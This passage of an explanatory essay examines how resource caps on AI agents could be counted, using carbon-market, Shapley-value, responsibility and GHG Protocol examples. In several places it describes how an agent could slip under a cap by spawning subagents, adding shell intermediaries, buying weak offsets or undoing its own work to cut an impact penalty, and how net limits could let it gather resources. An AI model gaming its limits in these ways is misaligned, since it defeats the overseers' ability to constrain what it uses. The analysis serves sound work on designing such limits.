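National accounts avoid double counting by including only the value each firm adds. Suppose firm C charges firm B $10, B charges firm A $15, and A charges its customer $17. Sales total $42, but statisticians count only the $10 that C added, the $5 that B added and the $2 that A added, which makes $17. They get the same answer by counting only the final sale.

Counting only the energy each agent adds gives 2, 5 and 10 kWh, which sum to the correct total however long the chain is. But this is the same as measuring direct consumption, so A is counted for only 2 kWh and can lower that further by having B do more of the work.

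E-ledgers give each kilowatt-hour one owner and transfer it with the goods, which is equivalent to counting only the final sale. A then holds all 17 kWh. B and C hold none once they have delivered, so a cap on what they hold doesn't limit how much they use. If A sells its work to a museum, the 17 kWh leave the agents' accounts. A cap could prevent this by counting everything an agent has ever held, but the totals would then be 17, 15 and 10 again.

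Another remedy leaves each unit with whoever used it and corrects both parties' books when one sells a reduction to the other. Countries do this under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement. In the *corresponding adjustment* that Center on Global Energy Policy's *How to fully operationalize Article 6 of the Paris Agreement* describes, a country that sells a one-tonne reduction adds a tonne back to its own emissions count, and the buyer subtracts one. Here is an invented sale of 5 million tonnes:

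| Million tonnes | Target | Actual emissions | Count if only the buyer adjusts | Count if both adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 95 | 90 | 90 | 95 |
| Buyer | 100 | 105 | 100 | 100 |
| Sum | 195 | 195 | 190 | 195 |

If only the buyer adjusts, the seller appears to have 5 million tonnes to spare. If it emitted them, it would still meet its target, but the two countries together would emit 200 million tonnes against targets that add up to 195 million.

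A country with a target only for 2030 could sell emission reductions made in 2027 and have nothing to add back to its emissions in 2030. The Paris rules therefore require it either to set out a yearly emissions path up to 2030 or to add its average yearly sales to its 2030 emissions.

Corresponding adjustments fix only one of the ways to count a reduction twice. The table applies them to the 3 kWh that C saved.

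| Error | What goes wrong | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Double issuance | C registers its new equipment with two programmes and receives credits for 6 kWh | Programmes check each other's registers |
| Double use | A buyer counts the same credits toward its cap this year and next year | The register cancels credits when somebody uses them |
| Double claiming | C keeps its lower count, and the buyer subtracts the same 3 kWh | C adds the 3 kWh back |

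People disagree about whether countries should also make adjustments when a company buys credits voluntarily. Climate Focus' *Corresponding Adjustments* traces the dispute to different assumptions about how accounting affects climate policy. If the country would have made the same efforts anyway, both it and the company can claim the reduction without raising emissions. If the country relaxes its other efforts because the reduction counts toward its target, the company's money may have achieved nothing.

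### Article 6 at the end of 2026

Countries have mostly settled the rules for Article 6. The Nature Conservancy's *Article 6 Explainer* notes that they made almost no substantial changes to the rules at COP30, the UN climate summit in November 2025. Checking whether countries follow them is at a much earlier stage.

Pairs of countries have signed more than a hundred agreements to trade emissions reductions. Carbon Market Watch's *A tick the box exercise?* (2026) found in April that only 20 countries had filed the initial reports the UN requires. These reports covered 43 trading arrangements, and all but 13 involved Japan. Reporting can also come late. Switzerland bought credits from a cookstove project in Ghana in July 2025, and nine months later the only public information was on a Swiss website. Countries are sometimes allowed to wait until their next two-yearly climate report. UNFCCC's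 *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from this November's summit, gives the next deadline as 31 December 2026.

UN experts reviewed the first six initial reports in October 2024. According to UNFCCC's *Implementation of the guidance on cooperative approaches referred to in Article 6* (2025), all five reviews finished by late 2025 found gaps, and two of the most common concerned how a country would apply its adjustments and how it would prevent a net rise in global emissions. In June 2026, Carbon Pulse's *Pitfalls in Article 6.2 reporting* (2026) reported that reviewers had still found inconsistencies in every review. Reviewers can recommend corrections, but they can't impose penalties or judge whether what a country reports is credible. When information is missing, outsiders often can't tell whether a reduction has been counted twice.

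The UN also plans a database that will automatically look for inconsistencies in countries' figures. In November 2025, its climate secretariat had a tool that checked the form and content of submissions, but the secretariat was only starting on the more substantive checks. It also lacked the money to finish the reporting platform that the database would work with.

A separate part of Article 6, paragraph 4, sets up a UN body that issues credits itself. Carbon Pulse reported the first approval in February (*UN approves first PACM credits issuance from Myanmar clean cooking project*, 2026). Each credit counts for one country. South Korean companies can use some of the credits in the Korean emissions trading system, where they count toward Korea's climate target, and Myanmar will use the rest toward its own (Dodds, *UN carbon market approves first‑ever issuance of credits under the Paris Agreement*,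 2026).

In October more than 130 organisations called for the suspension of these credits. Global Forest Coalition's *Civil society groups call for suspension of first-ever Article 6.4 carbon credits* (2026) lists concerns about environmental integrity, human rights and verification. Corresponding adjustments can't settle such a dispute, because they prevent countries from counting the same reduction twice but don't verify that it happened.

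### Ten kilowatt-hours that belong to nobody

Accounts can also leave consumption out. Suppose two agents use the same server, which takes 10 kWh to switch on and another 1 kWh for each user. Together they use 12 kWh. If only one had used it, the total would have been 11 kWh, so a consequential account assigns each agent 1 kWh and leaves the remaining 10 kWh unassigned. If each agent has a cap of 5 kWh, both comply, even though their total use exceeds their combined cap of 10 kWh.

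An agent that had the server to itself would have a count of 11 kWh and exceed its cap. It could get back under the cap by persuading somebody else to use the server too, which would raise total consumption.

Training a language model creates a similar gap. The developer would have trained the model even with one fewer user among its millions, so no user's consequential account includes any of the energy for training.

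Derek Parfit discussed this kind of reasoning in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One of the mistakes is to judge an act only by its own effects. Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm. The people who together cause the harm are the smallest group such that, if they had *all* acted differently, it wouldn't have happened.

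For the server's 10 kWh, that group is the two agents. It has to be the smallest such group, because otherwise it could include any number of bystanders. Parfit's test doesn't divide the 10 kWh between the agents, and he thought that dividing a joint effect could also be a mistake. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. A rescuer could join three others on the platform, or go elsewhere and save ten people alone. Dividing the hundred miners equally credits the rescuer with 25 lives, which makes joining look better than saving ten. But a fifth person is ready to take the rescuer's place, so going elsewhere saves 110 people in total instead of 100.

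The other three mistakes are ignoring small chances, small effects on large numbers of people, and effects too small for anyone to notice. Singer's argument about buying chickens depends on avoiding the first. Counting every small order as zero is an error like the second and third.

### Dividing the total with the Shapley value

Individual caps need individual numbers. Lloyd Shapley, an economist and mathematician, published a method for dividing a joint result in 1953. It imagines the participants arriving one at a time, notes how much each adds on arrival, and takes the average over every possible order. The first agent to use the server adds 11 kWh and the second adds 1, so each agent's *Shapley value* is

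$$\frac{11 + 1}{2} = 6 \text{ kWh}.$$

In general, if $v(S)$ is what a group $S$ would consume on its own and $N$ is the full set of $n$ participants, participant $i$ gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The shares add up to the total. Participants who contribute equally get equal shares, and one who never adds anything gets zero. Dividing two totals separately gives the same result as dividing their sum. Shapley proved that no other rule has all these properties.

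Both agents now exceed their 5 kWh caps, which is the right result because together they used 12 kWh and their caps total 10 kWh. With $n$ agents, each share is $1 + 10/n$ kWh. Three agents would have 4.33 kWh each and would all stay within their caps, with a combined use of 13 kWh and a combined cap of 15 kWh.

Using the Shapley value to decide what an agent should do next leads to the mistake in Parfit's mine example. Suppose the second agent will use the server in any case, and the first could do its work on a small computer for 3 kWh. The first agent's share on the server would be 6 kWh, which is over its cap, so it chooses the small computer. Total consumption is then $11 + 3 = 14$ kWh, instead of the 12 kWh they would consume if both used the server.

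The shares also depend on who counts as a participant. If the data centre's operator is included, it adds 0, 11 or 12 kWh by arriving first, second or third, because the server can't run without it. Its share is the average, 7.67 kWh. Each agent's share falls from 6 to 2.17 kWh, so both are now within their caps of 5 kWh. The server uses as much electricity as before, but most of it is now attributed to the operator, which may have no cap.

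The calculation becomes very large with many participants because the formula uses the consumption of every possible group. Twenty agents can form about a million groups, and 100 agents can form about $10^{30}$. Averaging over a random sample of orders gives a good approximation, and the server example is simple enough for a short formula. The harder problem is that only one group ever acts, so what all the other groups would have used must be estimated rather than metered.

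An agent can also change the shares by splitting up. Suppose the first agent divides its work among three agents, each of which uses a third of its 1 kWh. Four users now share the 10 kWh for switching on the server, so each of the three is assigned $2.5 + 0.33 = 2.83$ kWh. If each has its own cap of 5 kWh, all three stay under it. Their combined share is 8.5 kWh, more than the original agent's 6, so splitting up helps only because it adds caps. Treating an agent and its subagents as one participant would fix this, but it again requires a way to tell which agents are subagents.

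### How close each voter was to deciding

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, asked how close somebody was to making the difference. They count how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on that person. If the smallest such number is $k$, the *degree of responsibility* is

$$\frac{1}{k + 1}.$$

In an 11–0 vote, no single voter could have changed the result. If five voters had switched sides, the vote would have been 6–5, and any one of the remaining six could have reversed the result. So $k = 5$, and each of the eleven voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

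These numbers add up to 11/6 in the first vote and 6 in the second, so they aren't shares. In the server example, switching on the server depends on one agent only if the other stays away, so $k = 1$ and each agent's degree is 1/2. Multiplying that by 10 kWh and adding the agent's own 1 kWh gives 6 kWh, the same as the Shapley value. This calculation extends Chockler and Halpern's measure, which is about whether something happens.

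The two methods give different answers for the chain of agents. Suppose that A, B and C would use nothing unless all three took part:

| Rule | Each agent's count, server | Sum (12 kWh used) | Each agent's count, chain | Sum (17 kWh used) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference the agent makes | 1 | 2 | 17 | 51 |
| Shapley value | 6 | 12 | 5.67 | 17 |
| Degree of responsibility | 6 | 12 | 17 | 51 |

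Consequential counts can therefore add up to too little when someone else would have been enough to cause the consumption, and to too much when everyone was necessary. Shapley values add up to the correct total in both cases, but in the chain they give A, which used 2 kWh itself, the same share as C, which used 10 kWh.

Degree of responsibility is more useful for judging an agent's conduct than for dividing a total among agents. Chockler and Halpern also define a *degree of blame*, the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected given what it knew. Suppose an agent thinks there is an even chance that nobody else will use the server. It should expect a degree of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, so before starting, it could reserve 7.5 kWh for switching on the server and 1 kWh for its own use.

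Adding participants also lowers the degree that this measure assigns to each one. If one of the two agents starts nine helpers on the same server, the server has eleven users, and each has a degree of 1/11 for switching it on.

### Sharing between producers and consumers

In *Shared producer and consumer responsibility* (2007), Manfred Lenzen, Joy Murray and colleagues proposed a simpler way to divide consumption along a supply chain, without considering every possible group. Each firm adds its own emissions to those passed on by its suppliers, keeps part of the total, and passes the rest to its customer.

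If every seller in the chain keeps half, C keeps 5 of its 10 kWh and passes on 5. B then has 10 kWh, keeps 5 and passes on 5. A then has 7 kWh, keeps 3.5 and passes 3.5 to the museum that bought its work. The four shares add up to 17 kWh, and each party has some reason to save energy.

But the result depends on the number of firms in the chain. Suppose A puts a shell company between itself and B. The shell uses no energy but keeps half of the 5 kWh it receives. A then has 4.5 kWh instead of 7 and keeps only 2.25. With enough shells, A's share would fall close to 1 kWh, half of its own direct use.

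Lenzen and colleagues avoid this by letting each firm keep a fraction of the energy equal to its value added divided by its net output. (Value added is roughly a firm's sales minus what it pays its suppliers.) A shell that resells at cost adds no value, so it keeps nothing and A's share doesn't change. But a shell that doubles the price has a value added equal to half its sales, so it again keeps half the energy. Gillenwater objects to allocation by money because any financial arrangement can then move emissions between accounts, and even the prestige of a luxury brand affects the result. An agent that can set up companies or other agents could exploit this more easily than most firms.

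### Whether individual caps can limit the total

Let $T$ be the total consumption that a group of agents should limit, $c_i$ the count for agent $i$, and $b_i$ its cap. If every kilowatt-hour in $T$ appears in at least one agent's account, and every agent stays within its cap, then

$$T \le \sum_i c_i \le \sum_i b_i.$$

This bound holds even when some consumption is counted twice, but it breaks when some is left out. Such omissions are why the two agents on the server could together use more than their caps allowed.

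The bound can be very loose, though. If everything upstream is counted, A, B and C need caps of 17, 15 and 10 kWh for their chain to work. If they later stop ordering from one another, each can use its whole cap directly, and together they could use 42 kWh in total without breaking any rule.

The bound also rises with the number of agents. A cap of 20 kWh on each of a million agents allows 20 million kWh in total, and starting another agent takes little effort. Individual caps can therefore limit total consumption only if somebody fixes the total first and divides it among the agents, so that a new agent's budget comes out of that total. A parent agent already has to divide its own budget among its subagents in this way.

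One number probably can't serve both purposes. Gillenwater makes the same complaint about companies' carbon inventories, which are supposed to provide accountability, track performance and give credit for reductions. GHG Protocol (2026) now proposes a third statement, for emissions tied to certificates and similar contracts, alongside the ordinary inventory and the separate account of what a company's actions change. It reports strong public support for keeping the three apart.

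Each agent's upstream total could guide its purchases and count toward its own cap, while a separate shared limit would count each kilowatt-hour once. The shared limit would cover the electricity each agent uses directly and the electricity used to supply what any of them buys from outside the group. If C bought printing that took 4 kWh, the shared count for the chain would rise from 17 to 21 kWh, and neither B nor A would add those 4 kWh again. The electricity for switching on the server would also count once, so nobody would have to decide how to divide it among the agents.

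## Offsets, certificates and net limits

The booklet agent's count is 271 kWh when it includes the printing order and everything upstream of it, against a cap of 20 kWh. Suppose the agent pays a furniture factory to switch off machines that would have used 260 kWh, and subtracts this saving from its count. This brings the count back under the cap, to 11 kWh, although the agent has ordered just as many booklets.

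Whether it may do this depends on the kind of limit. Let $G$ be all the consumption that counts toward the cap $b$, and let $S$ be the savings the agent claims to have brought about elsewhere. A *gross limit* requires

$$G \le b,$$

while a *net limit* requires only

$$G - S \le b.$$

The agent breaks the gross limit, since 271 is more than 20, but keeps to the net one. A net limit puts no ceiling on $G$, because an agent that could buy a million kilowatt-hours of savings could use a million and twenty.

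The two terms also rest on different evidence. $G$ can be calculated from meter readings and agreed rules for dividing them. $S$ is always a difference from a baseline, even if the rest of the account is attributional, because nobody can meter electricity that a machine didn't use.

### How a saving can fail

Carbon markets have long experience with this kind of subtraction. A carbon credit stands for one tonne of emissions that a project has avoided or removed from the air, and a buyer who uses the credit to cancel a tonne of its own emissions is *offsetting* them. The usual tests for a good offset apply just as well to the furniture factory:

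| Test | How the factory's saving could fail it |
|---|---|
| It would not have happened anyway (*additionality*) | The factory was about to close for a holiday |
| It lasts (*permanence*) | The factory runs extra shifts next week to catch up |
| Nobody else claims it | The factory sells the same saving to a second agent |
| It doesn't move the activity elsewhere (no *leakage*) | The factory's customers order from a competitor |

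A saving can do fairly well on each test and still mostly disappear, because the losses multiply. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the machines would have been off anyway. If they would have been on, the factory makes up 30% of the lost work later, and half of what remains goes to a competitor with similar machines. The expected saving is then

$$260 \times 0.4 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \approx 36 \text{ kWh},$$

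and the agent's net count should be about 235 kWh instead of 11.

The buyer and the seller of an offset both gain from a high estimate of the savings. If a factory saves only half of what it promised, the agent's count still falls by the full amount, so the agent has less reason to complain than a customer who receives half the paper they paid for.

Sellers can also raise the baseline. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, studied chemical plants that earned credits by destroying powerful greenhouse gases they produced as waste. Once the plants could earn more credits by producing more waste gas, they produced more than ever before. The factory could similarly leave idle machines running so that somebody would pay to switch them off.

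### How often carbon credits fail

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst et al., 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects with 51 studies of similar measures that earned no credits. The projects had received credits for almost a billion tonnes of emissions, about a fifth of all credits issued by then. The paper estimated that less than 16% of these credits represented real reductions.

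| Type of project | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas | 68% |
| Avoiding deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial gas | 16% |
| More efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power | No statistically significant reduction |
| Improved forest management | No statistically significant reduction |

The remaining four-fifths of credits might be better or worse, since researchers could include only project types with rigorous studies. Even for the best type in the table, in which factories destroy a gas whose flow engineers can measure, about a third of the credits did not represent real emissions reductions.

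Keeping carbon stored permanently has also been a problem. California's offset programme holds back some forest credits as insurance against fires and other losses over 100 years. *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized* (Badgley et al., 2022) estimated that wildfires in the programme's first ten years had used up at least 95% of the credits set aside for fire.

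If the agent's 260 kWh of savings were as unreliable as the average credit in this research, about 42 kWh would be real. To bring its true net count from 271 down to 20, the agent would have to buy claimed savings of $251 / 0.16$, or about 1,570 kWh. A rule could apply this discount automatically, but an average discount only works if the agent buys average savings. An agent trying to meet its cap as cheaply as possible would tend to buy the savings that cost the seller least to provide, such as those that would have happened anyway, which cost the seller nothing.

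### Zero emissions at midnight

Companies make a related subtraction when they report emissions from electricity. This would help an agent meet a cap on emissions or fossil-fuelled power, but not a cap on energy, because it doesn't change how many kilowatt-hours the companies use.

Under existing rules, described in GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), a company with contracts for particular sources of electricity reports two emissions figures. The *location-based* figure uses the average emissions of the grid where the company operates. The *market-based* figure depends on what the company has bought, including certificates. Each certificate records one megawatt-hour (1,000 kWh) generated by a wind farm, solar park or similar plant, and the plant's owner can sell the certificate separately from the electricity.

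Suppose a data centre uses 10 megawatt-hours (MWh) every hour, day and night, which makes 240 MWh a day. It buys certificates for 240 MWh a day from a solar park that generates all of it in eight daylight hours. The grid emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh on average, and electricity that nobody has claimed through certificates emits 0.5. (All these figures are invented.)

| Method | MWh covered by certificates | Reported emissions (tonnes a day) |
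|---|---|---|
| Location-based | None | 96 |
| Market-based, matched over the year | 240 | 0 |
| Market-based, matched hour by hour | 80 | 80 |
| The same, but the solar park is on a separate grid | 0 | 120 |

Matching over a year lets the company report zero, even though gas or coal plants may supply its electricity every night. With hourly matching, a certificate covers only electricity used in the hour when the solar park generated it, so the company has no certificates for 16 of the 24 hours.

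*Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (Bjørn and colleagues, 2022) measured the size of the effect at 115 companies with approved climate targets. Between 2015 and 2019, the companies' combined reported emissions from purchased electricity fell by 31%. Without the certificates, the fall was about 10%, so certificates accounted for roughly two-thirds of the reported reduction. If the companies kept using certificates in the same way, 42% of the cuts they had promised for purchased electricity would not be real.

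That conclusion depends on the view that buying certificates is unlikely to cause anyone to build more renewable plants. Bjørn and colleagues cite earlier research for this view, which is more convincing for cheap certificates from old plants than for a long contract that helps a developer finance a new wind farm.

The gap between the two methods has since become very large for some technology companies. In *Data center emissions probably 662% higher than big tech claims* (2024), the Guardian compared the two figures for data centres owned by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple from 2020 to 2022, and found that emissions were probably 7.62 times as high as the companies reported. Meta's official figure for 2022 was 273 tonnes, while the location-based figure for its data centres was over 3.8 million tonnes. This comparison shows how much the companies' contracts lowered their reported emissions,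 but not how many of those contracts also lowered actual emissions.

### The plan for hourly matching

In July 2025 the GHG Protocol's standards board voted 10 to 1 to open stricter rules to public consultation, according to GHG Protocol's *Summary of ISB Meeting* (2025). Large companies would have to match certificates to their electricity use hour by hour, and the electricity would have to be *deliverable*, meaning it could plausibly reach the place where the company uses it. The consultation ran from 20 October 2025 to 31 January 2026 and drew 1,072 responses from 56 countries.

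Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) gives the results for the main proposals:

| Proposal | Answers | In favour | Against, or little support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly matching | 909 | 22% | 70% |
| Deliverability | 875 | 30% | 59% |
| Exempting smaller organisations from hourly matching | 748 | 76% | 14% |
| Letting existing contracts keep counting | 801 | About 90% | Not given |

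Only 12% of responding businesses supported hourly matching, according to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*. The most common objections were that the rule would discourage companies from buying clean energy, that it would be hard to administer and audit, and that it should be optional. Companies made up 43.5% of the respondents, so the result mostly reflects what the firms that would have to comply would accept, and is weak evidence about which rule would measure emissions best.

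Many respondents objected on principle, arguing that the market-based figure describes what a company has bought, not the electricity it physically uses, so the purchase and the use need not match in time or place. By that argument, a figure of zero is correct for the data centre at midnight.

This stems from a disagreement about how the rule would cut emissions, which the secretariat summarised for the board as two theories. GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), the summary of the July meeting, calls them "Three Pillars" and "Market Expansion". Under the first, companies will have to finance clean power where and when they need it if their purchases must match their use in time and place and be linked to new capacity. Under the second, annual matching and loose geographical limits allow more companies to take part, and their money speeds up the growth of renewable energy around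 the world.

The second theory fails if the extra money goes to plants that would have run anyway. *System-level impacts of voluntary carbon-free electricity procurement strategies* (Xu et al., 2024) tested several buying strategies with a model of the power system. Buyers who matched their annual use as cheaply as possible hardly changed long-run emissions, while hourly matching reduced them substantially but cost more. A model can't show how many companies would stop buying if the rule became expensive, which is the other side's main worry.

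In an informal poll on 14 July 2026, a large majority of the board supported developing two separate market-based figures, each allowing a company to make different claims. The details are still open, including whether companies would have to report both. The data centre might report 0 tonnes under one method and 80 under the other. Gavin McCormick of the non-profit WattTime told Trellis that there was also a third option, "cheap but more impactful", which is to invest in clean power or storage on grids that still burn a lot of fossil fuel. A company would report these investments by their consequences, whether or not it used electricity on those grids.

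The technical group was due to resume work in September, and the new rules will go into the same standard as the Scope 3 revisions, due in late 2028. Other organisations have moved sooner. The Science Based Targets initiative has made hourly matching optional for now, but its new rules will require major electricity users to disclose how closely they match, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026). *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes how Google already tracks its clean energy with hourly certificates.

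### Who may count a growing forest

The problem of subtraction is harder with forests, because a growing forest removes carbon dioxide from the air whether or not anyone has helped it grow. In 2025 and 2026 the GHG Protocol was divided over how companies that grow, cut or buy wood should count this removal.

The dispute was about a company's *physical inventory*, its account of actual emissions and removals. GHG Protocol's *Summary of ISB Forest Carbon Accounting Deliberations* (2026) sets out two proposals. Industry members and some non-profit members of the working group supported one that builds on the "managed land proxy" governments use in national inventories. Under this proposal, a company would report the net change in the carbon stored in a reference area of managed forest. It would also publish a separate statement of its impact relative to a reference level. It could not use the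 removals to cancel fossil emissions.

The other proposal is *activity-based accounting*. Most of the group's independent scientists and one non-profit member supported it. A company would estimate how a harvest changes the carbon in the forest and in wood products over 30 years, compared with a case with no additional human activity.

In an invented example, a district's growing trees take up 1,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and logging releases 500, so the forest gains 1,000. The district sells 1,000 cubic metres of wood, and buyers share the gain in proportion to what they buy. Under the first method, a furniture maker that buys 100 cubic metres would report a *removal* of 100 tonnes, and could improve its figure by buying more wood. Compared with no logging, and leaving aside regrowth and the carbon stored in furniture, its wood caused *emissions* of 50 tonnes.

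SourceMaterial's *'It's nonsense'* (2026) quotes critics in the working group who joked that a company could become "more carbon negative" by buying wood for bonfires at its parties. They added that recycled paper would look worse than paper from newly felled trees. In a pilot of the earlier version, 14 of 15 companies reported net removals, but these results were unvalidated and some may have covered only part of a company.

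Supporters reply in Andrews, Gallant and colleagues' *FCA Managed Land Proxy Plus Explanatory Memo* (2025) that their approach to forest inventories follows the recommendation of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. In their view, an inventory records what physically happened, and nobody can observe the forest that would have stood without harvesting. Effects measured against that hypothetical forest belong, they say, in the separate impact statement. Vaughan Andrews, who works for the timber company Weyerhaeuser, told SourceMaterial that an inventory can't support a claim that using a product is carbon negative. IKEA, another supporter, said it didn't regard harvesting in itself as a climate benefit.

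The board's members agreed that the first method matches national practice but conflicts with global carbon budgets, because those budgets already assume that forests will absorb this carbon. The discrepancy is 6 to 7 billion tonnes a year, about 15% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. They also agreed that a company shouldn't credit wood products with growth in forests that didn't produce them. They could not agree on whether either method was suitable for an inventory, or whether a separate impact statement would prevent misleading claims.

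The argument then turned to procedure. In April 2025 Nathan Truitt of the American Forest Foundation, who had co-written the first proposal, complained confidentially that the process had excluded relevant scientists. The board's chair consulted four outside experts, who split two to two. SourceMaterial reports that Truitt's complaint had cited all four. Board members Danny Cullenward and Heather Keith filed their own complaint in February 2026. According to the GHG Protocol, an independent review found "some process shortcomings" but no material breach of its rules.

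Cullenward resigned on 8 June. In his letter, which reddmonitor reprinted in *The Greenhouse Gas Protocol has "delegated forest carbon accounting standards"*, he called the review a cover-up and alleged that a confidential, industry-dominated group working with the standards body ISO was already drafting the rules. Tim Searchinger, lead author of the 2008 study of corn ethanol, also gave up his post at the World Resources Institute, which co-hosts the GHG Protocol. He objected to the substance and the process. Truitt told SourceMaterial that he stood by his complaint but regretted the secrecy. He also said that some of the scientists hadn't tried in good faith to find a compromise.

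The GHG Protocol says it has not selected an approach. It issued its land standard in January without forest rules and is collecting evidence until 1 February 2027 (GHG Protocol's *Steering Committee*, 2026). In October the World Resources Institute welcomed civil society groups' principles for governing corporate standards, which include safeguards against conflicts of interest (World Resources Institute's *STATEMENT*, 2026).

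The critics have the better case on the narrow question of what a harvest does, because buying wood does not cause the trees elsewhere to grow. If electricity use in the printer's town happened to be falling, the same accounting would let the booklet agent claim a share of the fall for every booklet it ordered, without getting any factory to switch anything off.

### When an agent undoes its own work

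Impact penalties can also give an agent a reason to offset, and the resulting saving can be real but unwelcome. Under an inaction baseline, the agent that rescued the vase could lower its penalty by putting it back on the conveyor belt. Similarly, if the booklet agent earns its reward when the booklets reach the museum, it could then collect them and have them pulped, so that nobody reads them or drives to the open day.

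The stepwise baseline removes that incentive. Victoria Krakovna argued in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020) that this goes too far, because some offsetting is desirable. An agent that goes out shopping has to open the front door, and people would want it to offset that action by closing the door afterwards, since strangers might otherwise walk in. But once the door is open, the stepwise baseline compares leaving it open with doing nothing, which also leaves it open, so the agent gets no further penalty.

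Her other example is a car that has to accelerate to reach its destination. By default, it then keeps moving, runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. The agent may be penalized for this predicted accident when it accelerates, but braking later, which is also a form of offsetting, does not change the penalty.

Krakovna judges offsetting by whether the effect being undone is part of the task's objective. The agent should leave the vase off the belt because saving it was the objective, but it should close the door, which it opened only to get to the shop. For the booklet agent, switching off servers that it no longer needs is good offsetting and pulping the booklets is bad. This criterion requires somebody to tell the agent which effects are part of the objective. A partial remedy is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the result lasts. If it received a reward for each day the booklets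 stayed on display, pulping them would reduce its total reward.

None of this would help the agent with the furniture factory, because a gain in one place can't cancel a loss in another under either relative reachability or attainable utility. If switching off the machines changes what the agent could achieve, that counts as a second impact and doesn't cancel the first. Kilowatt-hours can cancel because a net limit applies only to their sum.

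### Gross or net

The argument for net limits is that gross limits can forbid useful work. Suppose an agent would need 50 kWh to reprogram a school's heating, and the change would save 5,000 kWh a year. A gross cap of 20 kWh would prevent the agent from doing the job, and the school would keep wasting 5,000 kWh a year.

This drawback is smaller than it looks, because a gross limit already counts savings inside the boundary. If the agent finds a more efficient printer, and the account includes the printer's meter, $G$ falls and nobody has to estimate what would have happened otherwise. The limit leaves out only savings outside the boundary, and a person who finds the school's case convincing can give the agent a larger budget for that one task. The person then judges the estimate of 5,000 kWh before the agent starts, and an error in it doesn't let the agent consume more on something else.

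A net limit gives the agent a reason to find or produce favourable estimates of savings, and evidence from carbon credits suggests that even specialised auditors find such estimates difficult to check. Gross limits also rely on uncertain figures, especially for upstream consumption. But errors in those figures misstate the amount of consumption that took place, whereas an offset can let the agent subtract a saving that never happened.

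Even with perfect offsets, a net limit would not serve Omohundro's purpose, which was to keep a system from gaining resources. An agent could pay every factory in a town to shut down, then use the electricity they would have used. The town's total consumption would not change and the agent's net count would be zero, but the agent would have gained the factories' entire power supply.

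## How a limit on an agent could be written precisely

A limit of 20 kWh leaves at least seven things open. If two auditors are to agree on whether the booklet agent kept to it, the person who writes the limit has to settle all seven in advance. Here is one possible version:

| What the limit has to state | A possible entry for the booklet agent |
|---|---|
| Resource and unit | Electricity, in kWh |
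| Boundary | The agent, its subagents, and the printing firm's work on the order |
| Attribution rule | A job counts in full toward the agent that ordered it, and users of a shared machine divide its electricity by running time |
| Baseline, if any | None |
| Time horizon | From the agent's start to the delivery of the booklets |
| Savings elsewhere | The agent may not subtract them |
| Measurement and evidence | The operator's ledger for the agents, and a signed meter reading from the printer |

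An energy cap needs to be clear about whether it counts electricity or fuel. A gas power station that turns half of its fuel's energy into electricity burns 22 kWh of gas to supply the 11 kWh that the agent and its subagents use. The agent is then under a cap of 20 kWh of electricity but over a cap of 20 kWh of fuel. A cap on electricity would also leave out the courier's petrol.

The limit needs a baseline only if it concerns what the agent changes. The time horizon affects which evidence can be used: a limit that ends when the booklets arrive can use meter readings, while one that covers the next ten years needs a forecast. The entry on evidence should also give a default figure for missing readings. Otherwise, if a printer never sends its reading, its electricity would not be counted.

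### One order, five counts

The order comes to 211 kWh under the rules in the table, though other rules give different totals. The printing firm uses 200 kWh of this. The last column shows how many units of printing the agent could order without exceeding 20 kWh.

| What counts | Total (kWh) | Within the cap? | Units the agent could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own use | 2 | Yes | No limit |
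| The agent and its subagents | 11 | Yes | No limit |
| The same, plus the printer | 211 | No | 4 |
| The same, plus everything further upstream | 271 | No | 3 |
| The agents' use, plus what the order adds to total consumption | About 184 | No | 5 |

The largest total is more than 130 times the smallest. A better meter might correct an error of a few percent, so the choice of boundary matters far more here than the quality of the meter.

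Even with a higher cap, the limit must specify which consumption counts. With a cap of 200 kWh, the full order would comply under the consequential count but not under the count that includes the printer. With a cap of 250 kWh, it would comply under both counts, but not if the cap covered the whole supply chain.

### How the law counts the training of a model

Legislators have already had to answer most of these questions for one resource, the computation used to train an AI model. A developer may exceed the thresholds they set, but then takes on extra duties. To know whether it has crossed a threshold, a developer must count the computation it has used, and the rules for that count cover much more than a single training run.

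The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which operations count toward the threshold. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them when it enforces the Act. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

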